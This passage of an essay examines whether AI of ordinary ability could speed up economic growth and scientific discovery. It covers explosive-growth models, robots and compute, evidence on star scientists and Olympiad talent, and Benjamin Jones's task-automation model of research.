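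Their conservative case begins once AI does as much research as all human researchers together. It assumes that training runs have stopped growing and that AI does not speed up its own improvement, but that research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten million times over a decade. Under the formula, that growth would make technology about 50 times as advanced, equal to more than 300 years of progress at the usual pace. They calculate that a century of progress in a decade would need only about a 600-fold increase in research effort, a little less than doubling every year.

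The forecast's weak point is that it extrapolates far beyond the evidence. Bloom's estimate of diminishing returns comes from a twentyfold rise in research effort, but the conservative case applies it to a ten-million-fold rise. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse try another formula, in which extra researchers add less and less because work that must wait for experiments increasingly limits progress. With this formula, the same rise gives technological growth of nearly 20% a year, only slightly above the 15% that would count as a tenfold speed-up. That figure doesn't account for ideas becoming harder to find, and MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that the case is no longer clear once it does.

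### Growth that follows compute

In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Restrepo (2025) assumes that AI can do any kind of work if it has enough compute, including physical work through machines it controls. He uses the term "bottleneck work" for work that is essential to continued growth, such as producing food and energy. The economy can keep growing without more supplementary work, such as crafts and perhaps hospitality. He shows that as compute becomes abundant, AI eventually takes on all the bottleneck work, while people may keep some of the supplementary work.

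Before that point, computers and people depend on each other, so more computers are of limited use without more people; after it, their contributions add together. If AI does every kind of work, output is proportional to Q + H, where Q is the economy's compute and H is the compute needed to replace all its human workers. As Q grows and H does not, the growth rate of output approaches that of compute. A person's wage equals the value of the compute their work saves. In Restrepo's model, total wages end up higher than before AI, but their share of income falls towards zero.

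If AI also does research, growth is multiplied by 1 + 1/φ. This version of the formula has no penalty for parallel effort, which makes Bloom's value for φ 3.1 and the multiplier 1.32. The world's computing capacity rose about a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007, or 29% a year. At that pace, output would eventually grow by about 29% a year if AI did no research and about 40% if it did. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, the economist Robin Hanson reached a similar answer in 2001, with growth rising from 4.3% a year to roughly the rate at which computing capacity improved, which he put at 40%.

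Restrepo's model has no singularity because it takes the growth of compute as given. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, a richer economy buys more AI workers and better technology gets more out of each purchase, so growth can lead to faster growth. The disagreement is about whether a larger economy could expand chip factories and power stations at an ever faster rate. Either way, growth would be close to or above the 30% threshold if compute kept growing at its historical pace and machines could do all the essential work.

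### Why the machines need hands

If AI could do only office work, people would still have to lay pipes and drive lorries. Adding more AI workers would then run into diminishing returns, as adding more capital does today. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) adapts Restrepo's model to an economy in which machines can never do some essential physical work. The growth rate of output is then a weighted average of the growth rate of compute and the rate at which human physical work becomes more plentiful or productive. If the two had equal weight, and compute grew 29% a year with no improvement in physical work, output would grow about 14% a year. The equal weights are only an example, and growth would be lower if office work were a poorer substitute for physical work.

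Robots could remove this limit, but they add to the price of a worker. Erdil and Besiroglu mention industrial robots costing about $100,000. If every $15,000 AI worker needed one, their formula would give growth of about 7% instead of 30%. Many jobs need no robot, though, and a robot that worked day and night could replace several people. Mass production would probably also lower the price of robots.

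Carl Shulman expects robots to make growth faster still. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, he argues that today, new factories are worth less when there are too few people to run them. Once machines can do every job, industry can build more chips, robots, factories and power plants without waiting for the population to grow. The time the whole system takes to copy itself then limits growth.

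Shulman bases this estimate on how quickly each part could pay for itself. An H100 costs about $30,000, which a skilled worker paid $100 an hour earns in 300 hours. Expanding chip production quickly would cost more, because factories normally spread the price of their equipment over years. TSMC, the largest maker of advanced chips, had revenue of about $70 billion in 2022 and about $100 billion of plant and equipment, so it would have to more than double its prices to recover that $100 billion in one year. He thinks buyers would pay the higher prices when a chip could earn so much.

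He expects robots costing $50,000 to $100,000 to pay for themselves in well under a year, once better software lets each replace several factory workers. Solar panels in a sunny desert already take about eight months to generate the energy used to make them, and he thinks further progress could let solar capacity double every month. As proof that fast copying is physically possible, he cites duckweed, which can double in a couple of days, and some cyanobacteria, which can double in 12 hours.

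An economy would probably take longer to double than these payback times suggest. The $100 wage reflects the present scarcity of skilled people, and it would fall as AI workers multiplied. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, once AI workers are plentiful, an extra one adds only about $22,700 of output a year, so a $15,000 worker takes eight months to pay for itself. Chips are also harder to produce than duckweed, which grows from water, air, light and a few minerals. The most advanced chips require machines that only the Dutch firm ASML can make. Shulman's examples show that very fast copying is physically possible, but an industry might need many years to approach that speed.

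Shulman assumes AI at the level of the most skilled people, but his argument would also work with ordinary ability. An AI that earned $25 an hour would pay for a $30,000 chip in 1,200 hours, or about seven weeks of continuous work. When asked whether greater intelligence might have diminishing returns, Shulman replied that he had hardly relied on greater intelligence. Japan's economy is much larger than Singapore's because many more people do similar work there.

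### Nine objections

Erdil and Besiroglu also judged how likely each of nine objections was to prevent explosive growth this century if AI could do most or all human work.

| Objection | Their main reply | Chance that it blocks explosive growth |
|---|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | The rules would have to hold across the world for decades, against enormous incentives to break them | 10–33% |
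| Land, energy or other resources run short | Energy use could grow about a thousandfold and built-up land about a hundredfold | 10–33% |
| AI takes over tasks too slowly | The slowest plausible transition takes 30 to 40 years, with the largest gains at the end | 10–33% |
| Firms cannot get AI to do reliably what they want | People would have to keep about a quarter of all tasks, and AI output would have to be a poor substitute for theirs | 10–33% |
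| Research is harder than it looks | More AI workers could raise output even without new technology | 1–10% |
| Official statistics miss the growth | Past estimates of output show little consistent bias | 10–33% |
| People prefer human service | This probably covers only 5–10% of tasks | 1–10% |
| Earlier technologies did not speed up growth | None of them could replace labour so widely | 1–10% |
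| Physics sets limits | The economy is still far below them | 1–10% |

No single objection looks decisive, but together they are serious. If the nine objections were independent and each had a probability of blocking explosive growth in the middle of its range, the chance that none of them would block it would be only about a quarter. Erdil and Besiroglu judge explosive growth "about as likely as not", which they define as 33% to 66%, because they think the obstacles would tend to be overcome together or not at all. For example, AIs that were good at solving problems could find substitutes for scarce materials and also work out how to automate the remaining jobs.

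That makes the AI's ability more important than the growth formulas imply. Large numbers of ordinary workers might overcome some of these obstacles, but more capable ones would presumably overcome more. The even odds may therefore be too high for AI that never exceeded typical human ability. Erdil and Besiroglu list the economic value of superhuman intelligence as a question they could not settle.

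### Clancy's objection from history

Besiroglu defended his view in *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate with the economist Matt Clancy in the magazine Asterisk. They defined explosive growth as at least ten times the usual rate for at least a decade. If AI could do the vast majority of human tasks, Besiroglu gave explosive growth a 65% chance and Clancy gave it 10% to 20%.

Clancy accepted that growth had sped up before, and that several East Asian economies had at times grown by more than 10% a year. But economists do not usually attribute those episodes to a sudden influx of intelligence. Electricity, modern chemistry and computers transformed daily life, yet American output per person kept growing at about 2% a year.

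Besiroglu replied that those inventions could not replace human labour in general, so the supply of workers and researchers still depended on births. Farming and industry had sped up growth because they supported larger populations, which produced more ideas. AI would restore that process without the limits of human reproduction.

His answer explains why computers are a poor precedent for human-level AI, but it doesn't offer a better one. East Asian countries were catching up with richer ones and could borrow their technology. Their record shows that factories and cities can be built very quickly, but not what would happen if the extra workers were machines. The case that AI would raise growth still depends on growth theory, which Clancy doesn't trust for predictions so far outside past experience.

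Clancy also argued that, for more than a century, automation has freed people for other work without raising the growth rate. Suppose machines take over 1% of research tasks each year and the people who did them move to the remaining tasks. If every task also becomes 1% harder each year, progress continues at a steady pace, much as it did in the twentieth century. For growth to speed up, machines would have to take over tasks much faster, or take over all of them.

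Besiroglu largely agrees. He thinks the pattern will break because engineers had to design each earlier machine for one small part of production, while a larger AI model can learn many tasks at once. Shulman adds that earlier computers were too weak to be a fair test, since for most of their history each had processing power comparable to that of an ant's or a worm's brain. Even ten million H100 chips would add little to the processing power of eight billion human brains.

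Clancy expected "a billion little bottlenecks" to slow the change, such as crops that take time to grow, licensing rules and missing training data. In some work, extra intelligence might produce nothing of value. For example, if two rival advertisers each hired a million AI workers, their efforts could largely cancel out. Clancy still expected AI to raise growth. By the end of the debate, Besiroglu was recommending odds between 25% and 75%.

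### What the formulas count as a worker

All these models measure labour by the amount of work it does. In the first route, an AI that does half as much as a person counts as half a worker, so a firm must buy two and the price per worker doubles. In Erdil and Besiroglu's example, that would reduce growth from 30% to about 19%. Restrepo states the assumption explicitly, writing that "quantity has a quality all its own" and that enough compute can make up for any shortfall in an AI's work. None of the formulas contains a term for individual brilliance. The models are built on the assumption that ordinary ability is enough, so their results cannot be evidence that it would be enough in reality.

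The assumption is reasonable for the production of goods and services. American output comes from a workforce made up mostly of people of ordinary ability, and AI that could do each job as well as the typical worker would reproduce most of what those workers do.

The argument is less secure for research. When the number of researchers rose twentyfold, the number of exceptional ones presumably rose too, so Bloom's figures cannot show what typical researchers would have achieved alone. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite Ekerdt and Wu (2024), who argue that about half of the apparent fall in output per researcher when more people work in parallel is due to lower average ability, because the most able people became researchers first. Copies of a single AI would all have the same ability, so adding more of them might bring better returns than adding more people has. But if weaker recruits slowed research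 that much, progress depends on researchers' ability as well as their number.

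## Whether discovery depends on exceptional minds

A million people of typical ability might never have produced the theory of relativity. If so, a million copies of an AI with the same ability would not have produced it either. Their labour could help the economy grow for years by making more of what people already know how to make, but they would make few discoveries that lead to new medicines, materials or machines.

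This objection is harder to answer for copies of an AI than for people, because people vary in ability and identical copies don't. On a bell curve, about 32 people in every million are more than four standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread) above the average. Doubling a country's population also doubles the number of such people, but a company would still have none after doubling its copies of an average mind.

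Copies of the same AI model would not all produce the same output, because models generate text partly at random. If each attempt had a one-in-a-million chance of producing the right idea, a million independent attempts would have about a 63% chance of producing it at least once. More attempts would not help if the chance were zero. Someone would also have to recognise the right idea among the million. A computer can check a finished mathematical proof line by line, but nobody could have checked a new theory of gravity that way in 1915.

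Hardly anyone expects the typical adult to advance physics, so the useful standard here is the typical physicist.

### The Ortega hypothesis

The Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset argued in *The Revolt of the Masses* (1930) that experimental science had advanced largely through the work of mediocre people. He thought reliable methods and narrow specialisation let them get useful results without understanding much outside their field. Sociologists later named this idea the Ortega hypothesis. If it is right, copies of a typical scientist could do most scientific work.

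In *The Ortega Hypothesis* (1972), the sociologists Jonathan and Stephen Cole used citations in physics to test Ortega's claim that scientific progress rests on many small contributions. They found that even physicists who wrote little-noticed papers mostly cited a small, eminent group. If Ortega were right, ordinary papers should often have cited other ordinary papers. The Coles concluded that he was probably wrong, and suggested that science might advance about as fast with fewer scientists.

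But citations are an imperfect record of who did the work. Scientists may cite a famous author because the name is familiar, or cite the one paper that compiled a hundred forgotten measurements. In the life sciences, the head of the laboratory is normally the last author on a paper and the junior scientist who carried out the study is the first, so a citation to a star's paper is often to a team's work. The Coles' result shows that influence is highly concentrated, but not what the eminent few would have achieved without the others.

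### What Olympiad scores predict

To find out whether ability makes people eminent, researchers need to measure it before those people start their careers. In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) used scores from the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for school students. Each country sends up to six contestants, who can score up to 42 points each. They traced all 4,710 people who competed between 1981 and 2000 and counted their doctorates, papers, citations and honours in mathematics.

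Contestants scored 16 out of 42 on average. After allowing for country and year, Agarwal and Gaule found that each extra point was associated with 2.6% more papers, 4.3% more citations and a 0.03 percentage point higher chance of winning a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. Eleven extra points, or one standard deviation, would mean about a third more papers, 60% more citations and a 0.33 percentage point higher chance of a Fields Medal. That last increase is larger than the average contestant's chance of winning the medal, which was 0.2%.

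Agarwal and Gaule also compared Olympiad medallists who took a doctorate in mathematics with about 89,000 others who did. A gold medallist was fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal as someone with a doctorate from one of the ten leading departments. Only about nine people in the Olympiad sample won the prize, so the exact multiple is uncertain. But invitations to speak at the main world mathematics congress followed the same pattern, and points on the hardest problems predicted later success better than points on easier ones. *Finding Young Einsteins*, a follow-up by Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang covering the science Olympiads, calls such competitions a powerful signal of early scientific talent.

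These results count against the view that average ability is enough. Nearly all the contestants were already far better at mathematics than a typical student, yet differences among them still mattered, especially for the greatest achievements. But output rose gradually with the score, and contestants with low scores also went on to publish, so the data don't suggest a level of ability below which people contribute nothing.

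Agarwal and Gaule use "talent" to mean problem-solving capacity in the teenage years, whether it comes from birth, practice or both, so the scores don't measure innate ability alone. A high score might also raise a student's confidence or help them get into a better university, and Agarwal and Gaule could not test for these effects directly.

Opportunity also makes a large difference. Among contestants with equal scores, those from low-income countries wrote 34% fewer papers and received 56% fewer citations than those from high-income countries. They were also about half as likely to earn a doctorate from a leading department. Agarwal and Gaule calculate that the whole group would have produced 10% more papers and received 17% more citations if contestants from low-income countries had matched those from high-income countries. Some of the gap may come from talented people choosing better-paid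 careers.

For a company building AI, it hardly matters how much of a mathematician's talent comes from practice, because every copy of a trained model has had the practice. Opportunity matters more, because a copy without access to a laboratory, a budget or colleagues who take its ideas seriously could be held back much like a gifted student in a poor country.

### Finnish conscripts who became inventors

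Finland has data on a much broader group than Olympiad contestants, because its army gives conscripts an intelligence test. In *Living the American Dream in Finland*, Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues (2016) linked the scores to census and patent records to see who became an inventor. In that draft, a person's own education accounted for 81.7% of the variation that their model could explain, and IQ for 16.8%.

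A later version of the research, extracted in Marginal Revolution's *The social origins of inventors* (2017), gives a very different split, with IQ accounting for 66% of the explained variation and parents' education for 16%. This is probably because the later calculation does not count a person's own education separately. If a clever conscript takes an engineering degree and then patents a valve, leaving out the degree shifts the credit it would have received to whatever got him onto the course, which could be his ability, his parents or both.

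The 2017 version also compares inventors with doctors and lawyers. Parents' education was the main factor in who entered those professions, accounting for 40% of the explained variation in medicine and 53% in law, while IQ played a much smaller part. IQ therefore seems to matter more for becoming an inventor than for becoming a doctor or lawyer, which are demanding jobs but mostly involve applying existing knowledge.

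These percentages are shares of what the model explains, which may be only a small part of why one person invents and another doesn't. Agarwal and Gaule describe the Finnish link between test scores and inventing as significant but relatively weak. *The social origins and IQ of inventors* (Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues, 2017) shows that the chance of becoming an inventor also rises with a father's income in both Finland and the United States. Agarwal and Gaule cite American research which found that children from the richest 1% of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from families with below-median incomes.

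Holding a patent is also weak evidence of genius, since many patents protect modest improvements. The Finnish data show who becomes an inventor, but not how much of the progress comes from the best inventors.

### When a star scientist dies

If a few people drive a field forward, it should slow down when one of them dies. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested this in the life sciences in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* They identified 12,935 elite scientists, about 5% of the profession, using measures such as funding, citations, patents and membership of national academies. Of these, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. They compared 3,076 narrow subfields where these scientists had worked with about 31,000 similar subfields whose elite scientists had lived, and excluded the elite scientists' own papers from the comparison.

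After a star scientist's death, papers in the field by the star's past collaborators fell by 20.7%, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers, so the total rose by about 5%, though that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. The extra papers came mainly from scientists who had been working in other fields. These papers drew on different earlier research, and a disproportionate number became highly cited.

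Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that living stars had used their influence over grants or journals to keep rivals out. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge leading figures in their own field. After a star died, more outsiders entered the field if the star had been especially accomplished, and fewer if the star's close collaborators controlled funding or publication.

So a field can do without a particular star, at least late in that star's career, but it may still need exceptional people. Some of the newcomers may have been stars in their own fields. The median star died at 61, when much of their best work was probably already in print for others to use. The counts also exclude the stars' own papers, so they miss whatever the stars would have discovered if they had lived. Physics might likewise have reached special relativity without Einstein, since Hendrik Lorentz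 and Henri Poincaré had worked out much of the mathematics before he published the theory in 1905, but neither of them was a typical physicist.

The result suggests a problem for a workforce of copies. The newcomers were useful partly because they knew different things from the people already in the field. A company could add a million copies of one model to a subfield without adding any outsiders, unless it trained some of them differently.

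Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their findings to subjects such as pure mathematics, where teams are very small, or particle physics, where they are enormous. Losing one person could matter more in a subject where a few people work almost alone.

### Amodei's few discoveries

Amodei, who has worked in biology, estimates that the field produces perhaps one major discovery a year, and that these discoveries arguably drive more than half of its progress. Many are tools for measuring or altering living things, such as CRISPR gene editing, new kinds of microscope and cheap genome sequencing. He thinks biologists could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast if there were "a lot more talented, creative researchers", and gives three reasons.

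One reason to think discovery depends on exceptional minds is that very few people make major discoveries, and often the same people make several, which suggests skill rather than luck. American medical schools alone have more than 200,000 faculty members. If there were one discovery a year and each faculty member were equally likely to make it, the chance that anyone would make two in fifty years would be about 0.6%.

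Besides skill and luck, earlier success can help explain why some scientists make several great discoveries. A scientist who makes one gets more money, better students and first pick of the next promising problem. The star scientists whose deaths Azoulay and colleagues studied had received an average of $16.6 million each in grants from the US National Institutes of Health. If leading scientists also discourage outsiders from entering their fields, they may have made some of their repeat discoveries because nobody else was trying.

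Amodei's second reason is that someone could have made many of these discoveries years earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes. This example is weaker than it looks, because most of the delay came before anyone knew what CRISPR did. Biologists noticed the repeated DNA sequences in 1987, but experiments didn't show that the sequences help bacteria resist viruses until 2007. The first papers on using CRISPR to cut chosen DNA followed about five years later.

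Long delays could also mean that biology has too few researchers rather than too few brilliant ones. Thousands of copies of a competent biologist could have examined every unexplained bacterial sequence in the published data, including this one. Amodei also mentions mRNA vaccines, which were delayed for years because the scientific community gave the idea little support. Someone already had the idea, but too few others believed in it and it lacked money.

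Amodei's third reason is that successful projects are often small, improvised efforts or afterthoughts, which suggests that ingenuity matters more than money. Testing this requires knowing how many small projects failed. If nine in ten projects are small and size makes no difference, nine in ten successes will be small too. Some of his examples needed large budgets, and genome sequencing owed much to a huge public project. If nobody can tell in advance which modest project will succeed, it would help to have many more people trying, even if none of them were brilliant.

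His reasons show that major discoveries are rare and that resources alone don't produce them, but not how much of the remaining advantage comes from ability. His call for "a lot more talented, creative researchers" also doesn't separate the number of researchers from their quality.

Even if Amodei is right about the past, ordinary AI could matter a great deal. Suppose half of biology's progress comes from major discoveries, these continue at today's pace, and AI makes the other half ten times as fast. Total progress would then be 5.5 times as fast, provided the two halves are independent. Amodei doubts that they are, because he thinks nearly everything else in biology follows from the major discoveries. If he is right, AI workers would quickly exhaust what each new tool makes possible and then have to wait for the next one.

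### Routine workers and geniuses

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *Genius on Demand*, built a simple economic model of this division of labour. A routine worker applies existing knowledge, and a genius creates new knowledge to answer the question at hand. The model places questions along a line from 0 to 1, with a single known answer in the middle. The farther a question is from that answer, the less the known answer helps. At distance d, the value of each worker's answer is:

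routine worker: 1 − d ÷ q (and nothing once d is greater than q)

genius: 1 − η × d²

Here q is the distance at which a routine worker's guess becomes too unreliable to use, and η (eta) sets how quickly the effort of creating new knowledge rises with distance. Suppose q is 0.25, and η is 2 for a human genius and 8 for an AI genius. The AI value is higher because Agrawal and colleagues allow AI geniuses to be less efficient than human ones.

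| Distance from the known answer | Routine worker | Human genius | AI genius | Gain from replacing the routine worker with a human genius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.38 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | Not worth attempting | 0.50 |

If there are only a few geniuses, a manager should send them to questions at a distance of about 0.25, where routine workers can no longer help and new knowledge is still fairly cheap to create. Geniuses would add less on easy questions, which routine workers can answer reasonably well, and less on the most remote ones, which take so much effort. (If q and η are both high enough, the best place for a genius moves slightly inside the routine workers' range.)

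Agrawal and colleagues then add an unlimited supply of AI geniuses. At first, organisations leave routine workers where they are. AI takes over many of the questions that human geniuses were answering, as well as others that nobody had time for. The human geniuses move to the most remote questions, where their advantage over AI is greatest. Later, managers reassign everyone, and AI replaces all the routine workers if its η is no more than 1 ÷ q², which is 16 in this example.

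An AI exactly at that limit would be eight times as inefficient as a human genius. It would replace every routine worker but be no use on questions they couldn't already attempt. AI could therefore take over most office work without extending human knowledge. With η at 8, the AI could usefully answer about 71% of all questions, compared with 50% for routine workers.

Agrawal and colleagues don't include an AI routine worker in their mathematical model, but its assumptions lead to the same conclusion as the objection about relativity. They assume that there are already enough routine workers for every question such workers can answer, so more of them would add nothing. Without geniuses, half the questions in the example would stay unanswered however many copies of the AI a company ran.

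Two of the assumptions make the result look stronger than it is. Routine skill isn't abundant in most of the world, as months-long waits for medical appointments show. In the model, a genius's answer also disappears once someone has used it, whereas real discoveries stay available. If the answers lasted, geniuses in the example could settle one question at each end of the line, and routine workers could then attempt all the others, because each would be within 0.25 of a known answer. Exceptional minds would still be essential, but a few could keep a very large number of ordinary workers busy.

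### Finding problems and judging answers

Cheap routine workers are useful only if someone can give them suitable tasks. The economist Luis Garicano, commenting on the model in *The Economics of Superabundant AI* (2025), describes the "packaging cost" of turning a messy need into a task that an AI can attempt. This includes specifying the job, supplying the right data and checking the result. Suppose a solved problem is worth $100 and the AI solves 60% of the problems it attempts, so each attempt is worth $60 on average. If packaging costs $20, firms will keep creating tasks until they run short of compute, but if it costs $70, they will stop and some of the AI workforce will be idle.

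Garicano argues that what happens to workers depends not only on the AI's ability but also on whether it can finish a task without a person and whether there is more compute than there are problems to use it on. While compute is scarce, people keep their jobs because their work saves compute. If compute is plentiful but every task still needs a person, everyone keeps a job, but wages become more equal because deep knowledge adds less when capable AI is free. If compute is plentiful and the AI works alone, people who know less than the AI lose their jobs, while those who know more handle the problems it can't solve.

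Most of the work in research can be turning a question into a task with a measurable goal. The agents that closed 97% of a performance gap in Anthropic's safety project already had a number to improve, which open-ended research lacks. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two unpublished research questions from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome.

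This is what one would expect if AI had plenty of routine skill but lacked the judgement to do publishable research. But there are only two cases, and the judges had already worked on the same questions, so they may have had firm ideas about the answers. The agents may also have reached ordinary research ability, since that often isn't enough to get a paper accepted. NeurIPS rejects about three-quarters of submissions.

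Several studies of scientists who use AI tools, reviewed in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026), suggest a similar pattern. One, covering papers from 1980 to 2025, found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, while the range of topics shrank by 4.63%. More productive scientists may also be quicker to adopt AI, so AI may not explain the whole difference in output. In drug discovery, AI helped most with moderately novel drugs, and in firms that knew enough to filter out its false leads. In contrast, after AlphaFold2 began predicting the shapes of proteins, basic research increased on proteins whose structure was previously unknown.

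Bazzichi and colleagues also explain why firms might choose small ideas even with very capable AI. Combining ideas from distant fields is risky, but a success can earn a firm a temporary monopoly. AI makes such combinations easier for both the firm and its rivals, so the next invention arrives sooner and ends the monopoly earlier. In their model, increasing AI's share of research tasks can at first push firms towards bolder ideas and then, past a certain point, towards safer ones. Knowledge may still grow faster because small advances come more often, but its growth can slow if the advances become small enough.

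### Which work depends on the best people

Agrawal and colleagues give examples of routine workers and geniuses in the same occupations. A junior hospital doctor applies standard diagnoses, while a specialist diagnoses a patient whose symptoms fit none of them. A paralegal applies precedent, while a senior lawyer may develop a new legal theory. A programmer implements a known algorithm, while a research scientist invents one for an unsolved problem.

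Most working hours go to routine work, for which ordinary ability is enough. A payroll office, a bus company or a care home needs competent people, and its output depends mainly on how many it has. A brilliant bus driver, for example, still carries only one busload at a time.

The best people matter more in fields where everyone can use the same answer. A thousand adequate vaccine designs are worth less than one that works very well, because factories can make as much of the best one as people need. The same applies to chip designs, new materials and mathematical methods. Few people work in these fields, but over the long run their work determines how productive everyone else can be.

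Even in scientific research, much of the daily work is routine. Scientists clean data, repair equipment, repeat experiments, write grant applications and test the next compound on a list. Suppose an exceptional biologist now spends one day a week on the ideas that only she could have. If copies of an AI with a typical researcher's ability took over the other four days' work, she could spend five times as long on those ideas, even if the AI never had such an idea itself.

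## How many tasks AI can do against how well it does them

If copies of an ordinary AI took over all of an exceptional biologist's routine work, she could spend at most five times as long on her own ideas, however clever or cheap the copies became. If they also learned to do half of what she still does herself, she could do ten times as much of the rest.

The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, makes this comparison for research in general. He treats research as a long list of tasks, such as choosing a question, collecting data, analysing them and writing up the results. People can do every task, and machines, which include microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI, can do some. A laboratory with a fixed budget gives each task to whichever does it more cheaply, then divides its money to make the fastest progress.

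In this model, the effect of AI on progress depends on three things. The automation share, γ (gamma), is the fraction of research tasks that machines do. Machine productivity is how much a machine gets done at those tasks. The third, θ (theta), measures how badly a slow task holds back the whole project. (It has nothing to do with the θ in the formula for idea production given earlier.)

### How a slow task drags down the average

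Suppose a project consists of two equally important tasks. AI produces 100 units of one, and people produce 1 unit of the other. The project's output is an average of the two, and θ determines which kind of average.

| θ | Type of average | Overall output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arithmetic mean | 50.5 |
| 0 | Geometric mean | 10 |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 1.98 |
| −∞ | The smaller of the two | 1 |

Excellent work on one task makes up for poor work on the other if overall output is the arithmetic mean of the two, but hardly helps if it is the harmonic mean. With the harmonic mean, overall output could not exceed 2 even if AI's output rose to infinity.

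The harmonic mean is the right way to average speeds over a fixed distance. A car that covers 10 miles at 10 miles an hour and another 10 miles at 100 takes 66 minutes, so it averages about 18 miles an hour, not 55. If it covered the second half instantly, it would still average only 20. Amdahl's law, which limited the 100-day project described earlier, works in the same way. If a fraction p of the original work becomes k times as fast, then

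overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p ÷ k)

With p at 0.8 and k as large as you like, the answer is 5, which was the biologist's limit.

A laboratory can do somewhat better than Amdahl's law suggests, because it can spend the money it saves on fast tasks on the slow ones. When θ is −1, Benjamin Jones's formula reduces to:

cost of a unit of progress = (γ × √m + (1 − γ) × √h)²

Here m is the cost of having a machine do one unit of a task, and h is the cost of having a person do it. Halving the total cost doubles the progress that a given budget can buy. For other values of θ, the exponent b = θ ÷ (θ − 1) replaces the square roots, and the exponent 1 ÷ b replaces the square.

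### Unlimited skill at today's machine tasks

Official figures for the United States and other rich countries suggest that about a third of research spending goes on things other than labour. In his main example, Benjamin Jones treats that third as spending on machines and assumes that machines do half of all research tasks. Both can be true only if machines do their tasks for a quarter of what people would cost. If a person's work costs 1 and a machine's costs 0.25, a unit of progress costs (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1)², or 0.5625.

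If machines become infinitely productive at the tasks they already do, m falls to zero. A unit of progress then costs 0.5², or 0.25, and research moves 2.25 times as fast. Two equal factors multiply to give this gain. Machine tasks no longer slow research down, which makes it 1.5 times as fast. The third of the budget that paid for machines can now pay for people, which buys 50% more human work and multiplies the speed by another 1.5.

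Most of the gain in research speed would come from making machines ten times as productive as they are today, which would make research 1.7 times as fast. Making them a hundred times as productive would make it twice as fast.

Even 2.25 is too high, because much of the non-labour spending goes on buildings, chemicals, electricity and instruments, which AI cannot replace by thinking. If AI does only half of the machine tasks, progress is 1.44 times as fast, even with unlimited productivity at that half.

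That would still matter over a lifetime or two. Productivity has grown by about 1.8% a year in the long run, so growth 1.44 times as fast would be 2.6% a year. Benjamin Jones calculates that 150 years at that rate would make living standards about 50 times as high as today's. He calls AI with this sort of effect "economically meaningful" and reserves "transformative" for AI that makes progress ten times as fast.

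### Taking over what people do

AI could instead move into the tasks that people still do. If machines took over every research task at their present quarter of the human cost, progress would again be 2.25 times as fast. If they took over the remaining human tasks at exactly what people cost, there would be no gain at all, because the laboratory would get the same work for the same money. Human-level AI therefore speeds up research in this model only if it is cheaper than people. (The growth models discussed earlier add a separate benefit, which is that investment can increase the number of AI workers much faster than the number of people.)

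Tenfold progress requires both more automation and better or cheaper machines. The cost of a unit of progress must fall from 0.5625 to 0.05625. If AI took over every task, that cost would equal the machine cost, m. Machine costs would then have to fall from 0.25 to 0.05625, so machines would need to be about 4.4 times as productive for their price as they are now. The same formula gives the improvement needed when people keep some of the tasks.

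| Share of today's human tasks that AI takes over | Rise in machine productivity needed for tenfold progress | What a machine may charge for $100 of human work |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | No rise is enough | – |
| 55% | About 1,000 times | $0.02 |
| 60% | 116 times | $0.22 |
| 70% | 24 times | $1.05 |
| 80% | 11 times | $2.32 |
| 90% | 6.4 times | $3.88 |
| 100% | 4.4 times | $5.63 |

If AI could do less than about 53% of tasks, the tasks left to people would cost too much even if every machine were free. Just above 53%, AI would have to be almost inconceivably productive, but the productivity required falls quickly as AI can do more tasks. Benjamin Jones rounds it to 100 times at 60% of tasks and 10 times at 80%.

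The maximum gain also depends on the share of tasks AI can do. If AI had unlimited productivity, progress would be four times as fast if it took over a quarter of the human tasks, and 225 times as fast if it took over nine-tenths. Amodei's country of geniuses would therefore not make research ten times as fast if more than half of human research tasks needed more than a computer. Benjamin Jones expects the share to differ greatly between fields, with pure mathematics and software design near the high end and drug development and particle physics near the low end.

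All these multiples describe the initial effect. If discoveries get harder to make as a field advances, the later effect will be smaller.

### Cheaper or cleverer

A machine's ability enters the formula only through m, its price divided by its productivity. Doubling what an AI gets done for the same money therefore has the same effect as halving its price for the same work. An AI of typical ability that costs $5.63 for $100 worth of work would be just as useful as a genius AI that costs 18 times as much per hour and gets 18 times as much done.

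This supports the view that average ability is enough, since prices have been falling fast. At the prices given earlier, GPT-5 cost between 1/5 and 1/100 as much as an engineer on software tasks it could complete, and full automation would require it to cost about 1/18 as much. But in the earlier example where an engineer had to check every attempt, AI cut the cost of a repair by less than half. Cheaper AI won't reduce the cost of checking if people keep doing it.

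Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that checking will become the main limit on growth, because the cost of doing work falls with the price of computing while people can check only so much in a day. They also doubt that AI can take over the checking, since an AI reviewer may have the same blind spots as the AI whose work it reviews. How much this limits progress depends on how much of the work is checking. If checking made up 10% of research tasks and only people could do it, free machines could still make progress up to 56 times as fast as now. If it made up 25%, the limit would be nine times as fast.

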